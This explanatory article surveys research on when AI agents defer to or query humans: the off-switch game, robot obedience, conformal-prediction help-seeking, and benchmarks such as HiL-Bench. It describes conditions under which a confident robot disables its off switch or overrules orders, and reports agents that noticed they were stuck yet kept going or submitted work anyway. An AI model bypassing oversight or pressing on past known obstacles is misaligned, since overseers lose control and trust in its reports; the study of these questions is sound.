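A learner that defers takes up a person's time on every case, while one that queries can reuse the answer. The table compares the options for 1,000 camels on grass, assuming a loss of 1 per mistake, a loss of 0.02 per reply, and that the teacher's errors are independent.

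| Policy | Replies needed | Expected mistakes | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without asking | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Defer on every photograph | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| Ask once and reuse the answer | 1 | 100 | 100.02 |
| Ask five times and reuse the majority answer | 5 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

Deferring and asking once lead to the same expected number of mistakes, but deferral produces roughly 100 almost every time, while a single reused answer produces none 90% of the time and 1,000 otherwise. The five replies remove most of the risk of 1,000 mistakes, unless the teacher makes the same mistake every time, which brings the expected loss back to about 100.

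Deferral is the better choice when judging one case helps little with the next. For example, if fog hides the animal in a photograph, a person's judgement of that photograph doesn't help with another.

The comparison also depends on the teacher's error rate, which the learner has usually estimated from familiar cases. If the teacher is wrong 40% of the time about a new kind of case, the answer saves 0.1 per photograph instead of 0.4, and if the teacher is only guessing, it saves nothing. A learner that still assumes 10% will overestimate the value of asking and then apply an unreliable answer a thousand times.

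### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made the same kind of calculation for a robot that is unsure what people want. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

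A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human, the robot must choose one option for all possible values of U. Its gain from waiting is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected gain from waiting for the human's decision is never negative. Suppose the value of the robot's action, U, is 2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.6, because the human prevents the bad outcome and allows the good one, so the robot gains 0.6 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that the expected value of free information is never negative.

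Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, with the same probability when U is 2 as when it is −3, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A robot also gains nothing from waiting if it is certain that the action is good. In this model, then, a robot has a reason to accept correction only while it thinks it might be wrong.

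### When the human makes mistakes

The gain from waiting can become negative if the human errs. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 1.6 − 2.2e, so the robot does better to act at once when e is above 27%. If the robot is 98% sure that U is 2, the limit drops to 3%, so a confident robot will bypass a person it would consult if it were less sure.

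Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot with a bell-shaped belief about U:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Its slope, π′(U), measures how well the human's choices track what is good for them. P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human is more discerning. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

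A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

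The game leaves out the query cost. In the first example, the robot stops waiting for a reply if the query cost exceeds 0.6. When the robot is 98% sure, the limit is 0.06. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show that small changes to the assumptions that feedback is free, that the human is rational and that the game happens only once can remove the incentive to defer.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones in *Should Robots be Obedient?* The robot can treat each order as evidence about what the person wants, then do whatever its evidence favours. They proved that a robot that does this performs better on average than one that obeys every order, unless the person's orders are always the best possible. With a more error-prone person, the robot takes longer to learn but eventually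 gains a larger advantage.

The proof assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose the owner means only living camels and orders the robot not to load a bronze one onto a truck. The order is a mistake under all four of the camel learner's interpretations, so the robot would overrule it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm and made the robots more obedient.

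Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. This helps with the bronze camel only if the owner's first ten orders reveal the missing feature.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

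The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side private information. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, the assistant knows which version the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

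| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user allows the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code immediately and waits only with the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan has the assistant act without permission half the time, even though both are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

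Making the user better informed can reduce deference further. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant's best plan is to run one type of code without asking. Waiting signals to the user which type of code the assistant has, and the most useful signal depends on what the user already knows.

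The assistant could also describe the code to the user, who would then allow it to run only when the code suited the computer, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. But they also found cases where being able to send only a few more messages makes an assistant defer less. A learner that asks about a concept therefore has reason to include in its question whatever it knows about the case, such as that the camel has no heartbeat.

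### Budgets, batches and delay

People often limit how much of their time a learner may use. When they do, the learner should rank questions by how much each saves per minute of that time rather than in total. A five-second question that prevents three mistakes is a better use of time than a one-minute question that prevents twelve, as long as there are enough short questions to fill the minute and their savings add up.

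The value of a batch of questions is often not the sum of the questions' individual values. If the learner sends the teacher the ten photographs with the highest individual scores, all ten may show camels on grass, and after the first reply the other nine add little. Each question in a good batch is still useful once the learner has the answers to the others.

Even a well-chosen batch wastes questions, because the learner can't use the reply to one question to choose the next. Suppose a herder answers letters once a week, and the learner is looking for the cut-off for "calf" among 1,000 camels. Asking one question a week takes ten weeks. Each week's three questions would divide the remaining range into four parts, so the learner would need 15 questions over five weeks. At 31 questions a week, it would need 62 questions over two weeks. To finish in one week, it would have to ask about all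 1,000 camels. The best schedule depends on whether saving the herder's time or avoiding delay matters more.

Delay does little harm when the learner can correct its earlier work. If it sorts photographs by its best guess while it waits, it can sort them again after the reply. At the gate, the answer becomes less useful with each animal the learner lets out while waiting. Waiting can also put an agent at a disadvantage when it has competitors. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond consider agents that would each defer if they were alone. If each expects a rival to act without consulting anyone, both might act without waiting.

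An agent that can ask at any time also has to decide when to stop trying by itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The agent keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success and asks for help when the estimate falls below a threshold, though it hands over to a stronger model instead of a person. The method's guarantee depends on the estimate being well calibrated, so an agent that overestimates its chance of success will carry on too long.

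### Robots that ask for help

With language models, the ambiguous concept is often an instruction. A kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

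1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a share of its confidence.
3. The robot keeps every option whose share is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from about 400 earlier situations in which someone has labelled the right option. The designer scores each situation as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% success rate, the threshold is the 361st score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15, so if it gave 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, it would keep both and ask which to use.

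This works even if the confidence scores are poor. If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so it has a 361/401 chance, just over 90%, of being among the lowest 361. Ren and colleagues set the confidence threshold slightly lower, so that the robot kept more options and the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the step where the model was least confident in the right option. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

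The guarantee covers an average over situations and gives all failures equal weight. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time may still put the metal bowl in the microwave, so KnowNo does not replace a calculation of how much harm each mistake would do. The guarantee also assumes that the person always chooses correctly. If the calibration set contains only camels on sand and cows on grass, the guarantee does not cover cows on sand, and a robot that has learned to rely on the background will probably act on the first cow on sand without asking.

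### Asking early or late

An agent that works through a long task on a wrong assumption may have to throw most of the work away. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed one fact from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work, timed relative to the usual length of a run with full instructions. The missing fact might concern the goal, such as what to produce, or an input, such as which data to use. They expected the fact to become less useful as a larger share of the agent's actions already depended on it.

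The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the fact arrived | Tool-use tasks: goal | Tool-use tasks: input | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
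| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. The abstract's broader claim is that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The code-repair results contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 for questions about the goal and from 0.63 to 0.75 for questions about inputs. Each column of results rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. The results support asking about the goal early, but they don't support dropping a question because it is late.

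An agent can also ask too early. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Agents must explore before most of these gaps become visible. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An answer may therefore be most valuable before the agent can tell what to ask.

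### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions (3% against 11%), though the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of their questions.

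Each HiL-Bench task has three to five gaps, and an agent must fill all of them to pass. The table shows the share of tasks that models passed in at least one of three attempts in April 2026.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
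| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because an agent with a 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in April, 57.5% on the database tasks.

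The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, in 45% of one class of its failures, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing and acting in coding agents that met an obstacle they could not remove. The agents had enough evidence of the obstacle after an average of 7.5 steps, then made another 39 tool calls. About a third continued to the 80-step limit. They stopped much sooner when given an explicit tool for handing the problem to a human, but encouraging them to use it risked making them hand over problems they could have solved.

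Evidence from ordinary use is more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. This suggests that the agent's stops partly track its uncertainty, but Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

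Anthropic also found that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to find it less work to watch and step in than to answer a request for approval at every step.

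To judge whether a question was worth asking, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) makes this computable by turning each task into an optimisation problem with some facts hidden from the agent. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be if a fact stays hidden. Some hidden facts make no difference to the best plan, so the agent gains nothing by asking about them.

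### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking raises the model's expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, however serious or trivial the mistake it might prevent.

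After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more of the test tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and training on programming tasks improved its questions about databases, so it had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. Another language model played the human and looked up the correct answers, so the trained model got no practice with people who are mistaken or undecided.

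Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for HiL-Bench, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 scores 66.89 and GPT 6 Astra scores 65.32. All three scores are higher than both the best pass rate and the best Ask-F1 from April for models that had to ask.
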